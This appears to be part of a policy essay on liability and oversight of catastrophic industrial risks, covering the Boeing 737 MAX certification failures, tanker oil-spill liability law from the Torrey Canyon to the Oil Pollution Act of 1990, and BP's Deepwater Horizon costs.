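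Boeing reasoned that pilots could handle a misfiring MCAS because it would look like any other runaway stabiliser (the movable surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down), which they already learn to stop by cutting the power to its motor. Aircraft designs often rely on pilots in this way, and that isn't unreasonable in general. But these pilots did not know that the software existed, and Boeing had evidence that one of its own test pilots had reacted too slowly.

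Both Boeing and the FAA later concluded that Boeing had broken no certification rules. Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021) summarises an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which likewise found that both had followed the established process, though the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS, one of the aircraft's most dangerous parts.

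### A near miss, a crash and an estimate

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but not that the crew had used the switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

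Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser but did not name MCAS. Boeing told pilots about the software soon afterwards, and many were furious. On November 27 a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that a software fix might take about six weeks.

On December 3 the FAA estimated the danger with its standard method for aircraft already in service. It predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed MCAS, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The committee adds that this meant more than 2,900 deaths, and that the estimate already took the emergency directive into account. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, which it expected to have ready by July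 2019.

There was some logic to this, since the fleet was still small and most of the 15 estimated crashes lay decades in the future. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the estimate amounts to one crash in about 9,400 aircraft-years. If deliveries had continued at the same pace, the fleet would have flown roughly 270 aircraft-years between the estimate and the expected fix, which gives about a 3% chance of another crash. Marco News reports a fleet life of 45 years, which would make the chance smaller.

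That 3% depends on the FAA's assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. If the rest of the estimate is right, the risk before July 2019 changes roughly in proportion:

| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (FAA's assumption) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 25% |
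| 1 in 2 | 770 | 77% |

The committee thought the assumption far too optimistic, given that the test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. Of the two crews known to have faced the failure, one had crashed and the other had recovered with the help of a third pilot. The directive should have improved the odds for later crews, but there was little basis for assuming that 99% of them would respond correctly.

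The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) defends the use of such methods in general, since no aircraft that flies is perfectly safe. An agency that grounded every aircraft with a known flaw would ground a great many. But the review, which Congress prompted after the crashes, also made 13 recommendations for improving the method. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

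In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed the committee's leaders, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Bahrami later said he wasn't familiar with the details of the estimate. On March 10 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off, MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on March 13. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs since the Lion Air crash.

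### What the crashes cost Boeing

Boeing's shares fell by about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash, cutting its market value by roughly $27 billion. By the end of 2019 they had lost almost a quarter of their price, while the American stock market had risen. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, though the collapse in air travel during the pandemic gave them a second reason to cancel.

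| Penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in Boeing's market value over two days, March 2019 | $27 billion |
| Boeing's estimate of the cost of the grounding, January 2020 | $18.6 billion |
| Settlement with the Justice Department, 2021 | $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million fine |
| Second deal with the Justice Department, 2025 | $1.1 billion, including another $243.6 million fine |
| Fine proposed by the FAA, 2025 | $3.1 million |

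These amounts overlap. Investors were already allowing for the grounding, and $1.77 billion of the 2021 settlement was airline compensation for which Boeing had already set aside money. The fines were tiny compared with the commercial losses. Most of those losses followed from an order by regulators, so they weren't purely market discipline. Airlines had contracts with Boeing, and Airbus, the only real alternative, had a queue of orders several years long.

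Boeing was not judgment-proof. If each life is worth $10 million, the 346 deaths amount to about $3.5 billion of harm, and the grounding alone cost Boeing $18.6 billion, more than five times that. It therefore had a strong financial reason to get MCAS right. Under the Southwest contract, simulator training would have cost it up to $400 million, which would have been worth paying if the training cut the chance of such a loss by just over two percentage points. Boeing's managers presumably thought the chance of the loss was much smaller than that, as TEPCO's managers did about the tsunami.

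The criminal case ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge if the company paid the settlement and complied with its terms for three years. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former Boeing pilot. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department withdrew the charge in return for a new agreement with Boeing.

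O'Connor approved the withdrawal in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, though in his view the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Reuters, in Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company and leave it with no further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families*, 2026). Other families appealed and lost in March 2026, and the court refused them a rehearing in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Civil claims continue, and a federal jury in Illinois recently awarded $29 million to the family of one Ethiopian Airlines passenger (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

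### Did Boeing change?

While the MAX was grounded and the losses were mounting, the FAA ran simulator tests to measure how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. A staff report from the Senate Commerce Committee, then controlled by Republicans, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off, but nobody died. The three-year agreement with prosecutors had two days left, as the families' lawyer notes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The NTSB concluded in 2025 that workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts that hold the panel in place. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and the FAA for ineffective enforcement.

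The missing bolts were a manufacturing error, while MCAS was a design error, but the committee's 2020 report described warnings about manufacturing as well. It said that a factory supervisor, Ed Pierson, warned managers about rushed production four months before the Lion Air crash. When he suggested halting the line, as the military would, a manager allegedly replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Five years of commercial losses and a criminal agreement had not fixed the problem he described.

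After the panel blew out, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month and kept that limit until October 2025. The limit probably affected the factory more directly than any fine, because Boeing had less reason to skip steps when it could not increase production. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations in 2023 and 2024, including interference with the independence of the company's own safety officials.

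### What Congress changed, and what the FAA gave back

Congress had already outlawed such interference in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act closely addressed what had gone wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical new features. The FAA must also approve the people who act on its behalf, and it can fine a company that pressures them.

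The Act also required an independent panel to examine this delegation. In February 2024 the panel reported a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Another part of the law required newly certified airliners to carry a modern system for alerting crews to faults. The MAX lacks one because the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that installing it was impractical and too expensive. In 2022 Congress exempted two later versions of the MAX from this requirement in return for other safety improvements.

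The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production defects. It tried to return the authority in 2023, but the blown-out panel ended the attempt. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the FAA had used no objective criteria in deciding to return the authority and that problems found in 737 inspections were rising.

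From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) says that the two found comparable production quality over eight months, and on July 20, 2026, it returned the whole task to Boeing. This was a better test than anything that supported the 2023 decision. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and they may be less strict once the comparison ends. The trial also tested only whether finished aircraft matched their approved design, not whether Boeing's representatives would now report a dangerous design to the FAA. Boeing never lost its wider authority to act for the FAA on designs, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

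### The case for delegation

View from the Wing argues that the FAA has no practical alternative to delegation. It has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000, and historically the FAA has assigned fewer than 100 of its engineers to Boeing. The people who build a new flight-control system usually understand it best. If the FAA did every check itself, it would either take many years over each aircraft or approve things it did not understand. The inspector general criticized delegation at Boeing but also found that the FAA was short of engineers (Insurance Journal, *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog*, 2021).

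This is a good argument for using Boeing's engineers, but it doesn't settle whom they should answer to. On MCAS, the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had the expertise. They knew about the ten-second test and had asked about the single sensor, but the information did not reach the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure. Private auditors of AI developers would face a similar conflict if the developers chose and paid them.

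The FAA could reduce the conflict without doing all the work itself. The NRC charges reactor developers for the time its staff spend on reviews, so a shortage of public money need not limit how many engineers a regulator has. Hiring people who know as much as Boeing's engineers would be harder, because Boeing can usually pay them more. The FAA would still need some of Boeing's staff, but with more engineers of its own it could question them and review the most safety-critical parts of a design itself.

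## Oil tankers: from the Torrey Canyon to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

Boeing could pay for its two crashes, but a tanker often belongs to a company that owns nothing else, so a wreck destroys most of what the victims could collect. For more than a century before the first major tanker spill, shipping law also let owners limit their liability to the value of whatever was left after the accident.

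### A limit of fifty dollars

In the United States, this rule came from an Act of 1851. An owner who had neither taken part in nor known of the fault behind an accident could limit liability to the value of the ship and the freight it was earning. The Supreme Court later settled that this meant the ship's value after the accident, not counting the owner's insurance money, so an owner owed least when the ship was a total loss. According to a trial court ruling, *In Re Complaint of Barracuda Tanker Corp* (Metzner, 1968), Congress wanted to encourage American shipping by assuring investors that they could not lose more than they had put in. The cap later applied to oil tanker accidents, though nobody shipped crude oil by the tanker-load in 1851.

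On March 18, 1967, the tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto rocks off the south-west tip of England with 119,328 tons of crude oil on board. The Royal Air Force bombed and sank the wreck, but the oil fouled about 120 miles of English coast and 40 miles of French beaches.

The Torrey Canyon's registered owner was Barracuda Tanker Corporation, a Liberian company. Union Oil of California had the ship on a 20-year charter, and the fee it paid rose and fell with Barracuda's costs for wages, supplies and taxes. Metzner compared this to a firm selling a building and leasing it back, which gives the firm use of the building and a tax advantage without the burdens of ownership.

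In September 1967 Barracuda and Union asked a federal court in New York to limit their liability. Before hearing from the victims, the court provisionally accepted a value of $50, for one salvaged lifeboat. No court ever ruled on whether this was the final limit, though accounts of the case often treat it as such. Britain, France and Guernsey challenged the figure as it applied to Union. Judge Metzner refused to revalue the wreck, and left open whether Union could limit its liability at all. On appeal, *In the Matter of the Complaint of Barracuda Tanker Corporation* (Bonsal, 1969) let the governments sue Union over matters other than navigation, such as its part in designing and enlarging the ship.

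That November the owners settled with Britain and France for $7.2 million, split evenly between the two governments, which had sought $22 million. *Oil Pollution Settlement* (Muskie, 1969), in the Congressional Record, reprints a Washington Post report of the terms. The owners had argued that a limit based on the ship's tonnage, which many countries used, came to $4.2 million. Britain had gained some leverage when the Torrey Canyon's sister ship stopped for supplies in Singapore and the authorities held it until Barracuda posted a $7.2 million bond.

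Union Oil was large enough to pay the whole $22 million, but the company that legally owned the ship was judgment-proof because its backers had set it up with almost no other assets. Shavell's model takes a firm's wealth as given, but shipowners could choose how much wealth to expose to liability. The governments recovered a third of their claim, and might have recovered less if the sister ship had not needed supplies.

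### A limit that came with insurance

Britain took the problem to the United Nations shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In 1969 the largest tanker owners signed a voluntary agreement to reimburse governments for clean-up costs, and the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation (ITOPF) ran it. Oil companies added a second voluntary scheme two years later. The owners probably hoped to head off harsher national laws, but the schemes paid claims until 1997, while governments slowly adopted the treaties.

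The first treaty was the 1969 liability convention. It makes the ship's registered owner strictly liable for oil pollution, with a few exceptions such as war or sabotage. Victims claim against the owner and cannot sue the crew. In return, the owner's liability is limited according to the size of the ship, not the value of the wreck. The limit per ton was twice the earlier international one, so the Torrey Canyon's owner would have owed up to about $8.4 million instead of $4.2 million.

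A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must also have insurance up to the limit. It carries a government certificate of that insurance, which every member country must check when the tanker uses one of its ports, whatever flag it flies. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, so they no longer need to catch a sister ship to make a claim.

The second treaty, in 1971, created a fund that pays when damage exceeds the owner's limit, or when the owner is exempt or cannot pay. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. They pay by the tonne, mostly after accidents, so the levy is much like the retrospective premium that American reactor owners owe.

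Governments raised the treaties' limits on compensation after each spill whose damage exceeded them. The 1978 wreck of the Amoco Cadiz, which spilled 223,000 tonnes off Brittany, led to a revision that governments finished only in 1992. France meanwhile sued the ship's American parent company in Chicago and won about $200 million, far more than the treaties would have provided. In December 1999 the Erika broke up off Brittany and lost about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, and the IMO then raised the limits by half. The increase did not yet apply when the Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002 and spilled 63,000 tonnes. The treaties offered about €171 million, and Spanish courts later put the damage at about €1.6 billion. The international compensation fund at first paid only 15% of each claim. In 2003 governments agreed on a third layer of compensation for any country willing to join.

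The treaties state these limits in special drawing rights (SDR), the same unit that sets airline liability.

| Rules | Most the owner can owe | Total available for one spill |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 and 1971 treaties | 14 million SDR | 30 million SDR, later 60 million |
| 1992 revision | 59.7 million SDR | 135 million SDR |
| Since November 2003 | 89.8 million SDR | 203 million SDR |
| Countries in the third layer, since 2005 | 89.8 million SDR | 750 million SDR |

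In exchange for higher limits on their liability, owners got limits that were harder to break. Under the 1969 treaty, an owner lost the limit if the accident was the owner's own fault. Since 1992, to exceed the limit, claimants have had to prove that the owner intended the damage, or was reckless and knew that it would probably happen.

### One spill under the current rules

Suppose a tanker of 60,000 gross tons, about the size of the Torrey Canyon, causes $500 million of damage off the coast of Britain, which belongs to all three layers. The owner's liability is limited to 4.51 million SDR for the first 5,000 tons plus 631 SDR for each additional ton, or 39.2 million SDR in total. At $1.40 per SDR, that is about $55 million.

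| Layer | Who pays | Pays until the total reaches | Pays in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's liability | The ship's insurer | $55 million | $55 million |
| Main fund | Oil receivers in all its member countries | $284 million | $229 million |
| Third layer | Oil receivers in the countries that joined it | $1.05 billion | $216 million |

The victims would receive the full $500 million. In a country that belongs to the main fund but not the third layer, they would receive $284 million, or 57 cents on the dollar. Mainland China has joined the liability convention but neither fund, so victims there would receive 11 cents on the dollar under the treaties, plus anything paid by a small national scheme.

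Beyond the first $55 million of damage, the treaties give the owner little reason to care how large the spill is. Under a voluntary agreement of 2006, insurers in the main shipowners' group refund half of what the third layer pays, which restores a little of the incentive to limit spills. An oil company pays the same levy per tonne whether it charters a decrepit ship or a good one, so the levy is also a flat premium.

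French courts bypassed this arrangement after the Erika spill. The oil company Total had vetted the ship and shipped the cargo, and the courts ruled that its careless inspection amounted to recklessness. They held Total liable, along with the ship's owner, manager and certifier, for about €200 million. The judgment gave charterers a reason to inspect ships properly, but an oil company can't easily predict whether a court will find its inspections reckless.

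### The Exxon Valdez

The United States never joined these treaties, mainly because members of Congress did not want them to override state laws that set no limit on liability. Until 1990 a federal clean-up law limited a tanker owner's liability to $150 per gross ton unless the owner was seriously at fault.

Shortly after midnight on March 24, 1989, the Exxon Valdez left the shipping lane in Prince William Sound, Alaska, to avoid ice, and hit a reef. The captain, who Exxon knew had relapsed after treatment for alcoholism, had left a junior officer in charge of the bridge. The ship spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil, or about 37,000 tonnes. The spill ranks only 36th in size among tanker spills since 1967, but it happened in an enclosed sound full of fish and seabirds.

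| Cost to Exxon | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clean-up | $2.1 billion |
| Civil settlement with the federal and Alaskan governments, 1991 | $900 million |
| Criminal fine and restitution | $125 million |
| Early settlements with fishermen, landowners and others | $303 million |
| Punitive damages as the Supreme Court left them, 2008 | $507.5 million |

Together these come to about $3.9 billion, before interest on the punitive damages. At $150 per ton, the federal limit for the ship would have been about $14 million. Exxon paid far more because Alaska's law set no limit, the captain's history made fault easy to argue, and the company's name was on the ship. It could also afford to, having made more than $5 billion in profit in 1988. The Exxon Valdez was a much better test of market discipline than the Torrey Canyon because its owner was rich and easy to identify, and victims could sue it where the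 harm occurred.

The courts took 14 years to settle the punitive damages. In 1994 a jury in Anchorage awarded more than 30,000 fishermen, Alaska Natives and others $5 billion, about a year of Exxon's profits. Appeal judges cut this to $2.5 billion. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages in such a maritime case should not exceed the compensation, which was $507.5 million. Its main concern was that companies could not predict such awards. This is a milder form of the fear of courts that Schwartzstein and Shleifer describe.

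The ruling probably weakened deterrence only a little. The economic case for making wrongdoers pay more than the harm they caused is strongest when they may never face a claim, and nobody could overlook the Exxon Valdez spill. But that reasoning works only if compensation covers the whole harm, and courts usually award nothing for the grief of a fishing town or for wildlife that nobody owns.

### What Congress enacted in 1990

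Congress had been trying for about fifteen years to pass a general law on oil spills, but had stalled on whether federal or international rules should replace state rules. The Exxon Valdez spill ended the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act passed both houses without a dissenting vote and became law in August 1990.

The Act makes a ship's owner and operator strictly liable for clean-up costs, lost earnings and damage to natural resources. Claims for losses such as dead seabirds were rare before 1989 but afterwards became an expected part of the cost of a spill (Helm et al., 2006). The Act raised the liability limit for large tankers to $1,200 per gross ton, eight times the old rate, and set a separate limit for offshore wells. The Coast Guard adjusts the limits for inflation, and in 2023 it set the limit for large double-hulled tankers at $2,500 per ton. At that rate, the 60,000-ton tanker in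 the example above would owe up to $150 million in American waters, nearly three times as much as off Britain.

Under the Oil Pollution Act, an owner loses the limit on liability if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, or if the owner fails to report it or to cooperate with the clean-up. Many accidents involve the breach of some safety rule, so an owner can't rely on the limit. States may also impose unlimited liability. Under the treaties, by contrast, owners lose the limit only in extreme cases.

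Shipowners have a reason to follow safety rules if breaking them removes the cap on their liability. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) describes such a rule for single-hulled tankers. Before entering or leaving port, the ship's officers must calculate how much water will lie beneath the hull, and the owner loses the cap if they do it improperly. The Price-Anderson Act gives reactor owners no such incentive, since its cap applies to careless and careful operators alike.

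If the owner can't pay or the liability limit applies, a federal trust fund can spend up to $1 billion on a single spill. A tax on oil, at first 5 cents a barrel, supplies the money. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls and phased older single-hulled ships out of most American waters between 1995 and 2015.

Higher liability also pushed some of the tanker business towards independent owners, which Congress can't have wanted. Their share of the world's tankers grew after 1990, and the National Research Council reports that some large oil companies had left the business in large part to avoid being liable. Unlimited liability can therefore move a dangerous activity towards firms with fewer assets to lose, unless those firms are also required to carry insurance.

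### The insurers who would not sign

Under the Act, a ship needs a certificate of financial responsibility to trade to the United States. To get one, its owner must show that it can pay up to the liability limit. The U.S. Coast Guard (1994) issued a rule that July that set December 28 as the start date.

Most of the world's shipowners insure their liabilities through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutual insurers that the owners control. According to Marine Link's *OPA 90 Update*, the rule required the ship's pollution insurer to act as guarantor, and the clubs refused. Claimants could sue a guarantor directly, and a guarantor could not use most of the defences an insurer has against its own member, such as unpaid premiums or an unseaworthy ship. West of England's *OPA 90* (1994), a notice from one club to its members, confirmed that the club's board would not submit to direct claims.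 The clubs had accepted direct claims under the 1969 convention, where the limit on liability held in nearly every case. The guarantee also had a limit, but the clubs seem to have doubted that American courts would enforce it.

Tankers could not unload without certificates, and the industry warned of a "train wreck" in oil imports. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reported that six members of Congress asked for a delay because they feared a serious disruption of imports. That year, the Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* reported that the Coast Guard had studied the danger and concluded that other guarantors would appear. The industry disputed that finding, according to Marine Link's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda*.

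The Coast Guard was right, though only just. Six days before the deadline, two Bermuda companies were ready to sell guarantees (The Royal Gazette, *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line*). One of them, First Line, charged tankers carrying crude 50 cents per ton of the ship's size each year, plus 25 to 40 cents per ton for each voyage, depending on the ship's age (Maritime Reporter, 1994). A 60,000-ton tanker making six voyages a year would have paid between $120,000 and $174,000, or about two or three cents for each barrel it delivered. The trade continued, and in 1996 the managers of three of the clubs helped set up another guarantor (UK P&I Club, *US Oil Pollution*, 1998), so the established insurers returned to the business indirectly.

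Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, so nobody found out whether manufacturers would have stayed away without a cap. The tanker insurers did carry out their threat, and other sellers took their place. The comparison is a little unfair to the nuclear industry, whose manufacturers had no comparable backing. The clubs went on selling ordinary pollution cover of up to $500 million per ship, and owners could buy another $200 million, so a Bermuda guarantor mostly bore the risk that a club would refuse to pay.

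### Spills were falling before the Act

The longest record of spills comes from ITOPF, which still advises on them and has counted them worldwide since 1970. The shipping industry funds ITOPF, but large spills are hard to hide. *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*, published by ITOPF, excludes spills caused by acts of war and includes oil that burned or sank with the ship.

| Period | Spills of 7 tonnes or more | Spills over 700 tonnes | Oil lost (tonnes) |
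|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 788 | 245 | 3.2 million |
| 1980s | 454 | 94 | 1.2 million |
| 1990s | 358 | 77 | 1.1 million |
| 2000s | 181 | 32 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 63 | 18 | 164,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 43 | 14 | 42,000 |

Large spills fell by 62% between the 1970s and the 1980s, before the Exxon Valdez spill and the Oil Pollution Act, and before almost any tanker had a double hull. Oil shipments shrank in the early 1980s after prices rose, which explains part of the decline. Governments had also agreed on treaties in the 1970s that required safer ship design, better navigation equipment and separate tanks for ballast water.

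The record in American waters suggests a real change around 1990. Tankers and barges there had 18 spills of more than a million gallons between 1973 and 1990, and none between 1991 and 1995. If the old rate of one a year had continued, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1%. Large spills continued elsewhere, and five of the 20 largest tanker spills since 1967 happened between 1991 and 1993, off Angola, Italy, Spain, Mozambique and Shetland.

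The National Research Council, which Congress asked to review the double-hull requirement, credited the fall in spills after the 1990 Act to owners' awareness of what a spill could now cost them, stricter port inspections and better vetting by charterers. Double hulls were not the reason, because the first compulsory retirements of single-hulled tankers came only in 1995. The Council based much of its explanation on the judgement of people in the industry, and it could not show from the data that the ships calling at American ports had improved.

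In *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (2008), Homan and Steiner, two economists formerly at the Coast Guard, estimated that the Act's measures other than double hulls reduced spills over 10,000 gallons by about 63% in a typical year. They modelled the yearly number of these spills from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, and the oil price. Their model predicted 26 such spills in 2004 without the Act, and there were five.

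The 63% is probably too high. The model represents the Act with a variable that switches on in 1991 and stays on, so the estimate also includes the effects of other changes at about that time, such as public anger after the Exxon Valdez and new state laws. The prediction for 2004 rests on only fifteen years of earlier data, and it implies that spills would have risen after 1990 although they had been falling before. Glen (2010), in *Modelling the impact of double hull technology on oil spill numbers*, found no significant effect of regulatory changes on ITOPF's worldwide spill counts from 1970 to 2005. These results needn't conflict, because a law that improved ships calling at US ports could have had little effect on the world total.

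### What double hulls added

A double-hulled tanker has a second steel skin inside the first, and the space between them is empty or holds ballast water. A rock or another ship can tear the outer skin without releasing any cargo. The National Research Council calculated how a range of ship designs would behave in collisions and groundings, and projected that replacing the whole fleet with double-hulled tankers would prevent four out of five spills from these accidents and cut the oil released by two-thirds.

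Later accidents made it possible to test the projection. Coast Guard investigators recorded the size of the spill in individual accidents from 2001 to 2008, when single- and double-hulled vessels were sailing at the same time. Statistical analysis of those records, adjusted for other differences between the accidents, suggests that double hulls reduced the average spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. This is better evidence than the trends, because a general improvement in shipping would affect both kinds of vessel. Double-hulled ships may still have been newer and better run in ways that were not recorded.

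A double hull does not stop a ship from hitting something, according to a review for PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors tankers in Prince William Sound. The review also found that newer single-hulled ships with separate ballast tanks had spill rates similar to those of double-hulled ships. Some early double-hulled designs performed worse than expected. Ships with a single cargo tank across the whole width could spill about twice as much as ships with divided tanks, and some could become unstable while loading. These designs complied with the rules because the rules had been written for single hulls.

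The National Research Council estimated that double hulls would cost the world fleet about $30 billion more over 20 years, or about 10 cents per barrel carried. The council found that collisions and groundings had caused about 70% of the oil lost in the preceding 15 years. If that share holds, its projection implies that double hulls would prevent the loss of about 53,000 tonnes a year at the 1990s rate of loss, for roughly $28,000 a tonne. The Exxon Valdez cost over $80,000 a tonne in clean-up and the civil settlement alone, and the Prestige about €25,000 a tonne. Some of the largest spills happened hundreds of miles out to sea and needed almost no response, so double hulls look worth the money for ships that approach valuable coasts but doubtful for the average spill.

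The United States proposed an international double-hull rule in November 1990, and the IMO adopted one that took effect in July 1993. European governments pressed for a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers after the Erika and Prestige spills. The spread of double hulls was perhaps the Act's largest effect on the world's coasts, since a major oil market can change the ships that visit other countries too. Only one of the 20 largest tanker spills has happened since 2000. The Sanchi, which had a double hull, lost 113,000 tonnes of light oil after a collision off Shanghai in 2018.

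American spills are now so rare that the people who know how to handle them are retiring without successors, according to Marine Link's *Tanker Spills and Preserving OPA 90 Experience* (2023).

### Tankers outside the system

These protections work only if a tanker has a traceable owner, real insurance and a reason to visit ports that check its papers. Since 2022 a growing number of tankers have had none of these. In December 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies barred their shipping companies and insurers from handling Russian crude sold above a set price. Russia and its traders turned to old tankers with obscure owners, doubtful insurance and flags of countries that do few inspections. Similar ships already carried Iranian and Venezuelan oil. Estimates of this "shadow fleet" range from several hundred ships to more than a thousand, depending on the definition, and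 by the end of 2025 the EU had sanctioned nearly 600.

The owners of shadow tankers resemble Barracuda but can be harder to trace. Britain and France knew that Union Oil was behind the Torrey Canyon, while the company behind a shadow tanker may be only a name and a post-office box. The insurance clubs and large oil companies that used to inspect such ships no longer deal with them. In 2025 it emerged that a Norwegian firm, Ro Marine, had issued false insurance papers to dozens of ships, many of them in the Russian trade.

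If the 60,000-ton tanker in the earlier example had worthless insurance, victims in Britain would still receive their $500 million, because the funds pay when an owner can't. But oil importers in the member countries would have to cover the $55 million from the ship's insurer and the $108 million that insurers would have refunded to the third layer. In a country that had joined only the liability convention, the victims might receive nothing.

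Several ships have already come close. The Pablo, an empty tanker with no known insurer, exploded off Malaysia in May 2023, killing three crew members, and the wreck lay there for months. In January 2025 the Eventin lost power off the German island of Rügen with about 99,000 tonnes of Russian oil on board, and German tugs towed it to safety.

The worst recent spill in the region involved a different kind of ship. In December 2024 two Russian river tankers, both more than fifty years old, broke up in a storm near the Kerch Strait and spilled at least 2,400 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. A tanker of the same type had broken up in a storm in the strait in 2007, also spilling heavy fuel oil. Its insurance covered only 3 million SDR, although the treaty limit had been 4.51 million for four years. Russia, a party to the treaties, was responsible for checking the insurance.

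ITOPF's counts show a small rise in spills that may have something to do with shadow tankers. Spills of 7 tonnes or more averaged 7.2 a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 6.3 a year in the 2010s. There were six large spills in 2024, the most for many years, and three in 2025, when tankers lost about 4,000 tonnes of oil in total. The numbers are so small that the rise could be due to chance. They also exclude acts of war, such as the Ukrainian drone attacks on two shadow tankers in the Black Sea in November 2025.

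Coastal countries can do little about a tanker that passes without stopping at their ports. The treaties require them to check the insurance of ships that use their ports, but the law of the sea gives a passing ship the right to continue. In December 2024, northern European countries including Britain, Denmark and Finland began asking suspect tankers for proof of insurance as they passed. A ship can decline, and the main consequence so far is that the country can propose it for sanctions, which many of these ships already face.

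## Oil and gas drilling: a firm that could pay and firms that could not

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 also covers offshore wells, and it capped liability for damages from one spill at $75 million. In 2010 a well belonging to BP, one of the world's largest oil companies, did damage hundreds of times greater than that cap. Thousands of small drillers in Texas could each do far less harm, but many could pay for almost none of it. Together, the two cases test whether liability caps and insolvency make drillers careless.

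### The cap that BP waived

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Eleven workers died. The well leaked for 87 days and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels, nearly twenty times what the Exxon Valdez had spilled. By early 2018, BP put its total cost at about $65 billion. The liability cap was about a tenth of one per cent of that.

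The cap limited only damages, such as lost income and harm to property or wildlife. A well's owner had to pay the whole cost of the clean-up, and fines under other laws were also outside the cap. As with tankers, the cap did not apply in cases such as gross negligence.

| Cost to BP | Amount | Within the federal cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | About $14 billion | No |
| Criminal settlement, 2012 | $4 billion | No |
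| Civil penalty under the Clean Water Act | $5.5 billion | No |
| Damage to natural resources | $8.1 billion | Yes |
| Economic claims of states and local governments | $5.9 billion | Yes |

Most of the rest went to businesses and individuals, and the cap would also have limited their claims. So even with the cap in force, BP would have owed more than $23 billion.

BP gave up the liability cap in October 2010, before any court had decided whether it applied. By then BP had promised $20 billion for a compensation fund at President Obama's urging, and Obama had publicly accused it of recklessness. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, attribute the waiver to political pressure and to BP's need to keep selling to American consumers. BP also held more than a third of the Gulf's deepwater reserves. The waiver probably cost BP little, because a federal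 judge's 2014 finding of gross negligence would have removed the cap anyway.

BP's shares lost more than half their value, about $100 billion, in the ten weeks after the explosion. The spill eventually cost the company $65 billion, about four times its 2009 profit. The shares lost more than that perhaps because investors feared bankruptcy or exclusion from the Gulf. BP survived, but it suspended its dividend and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets.

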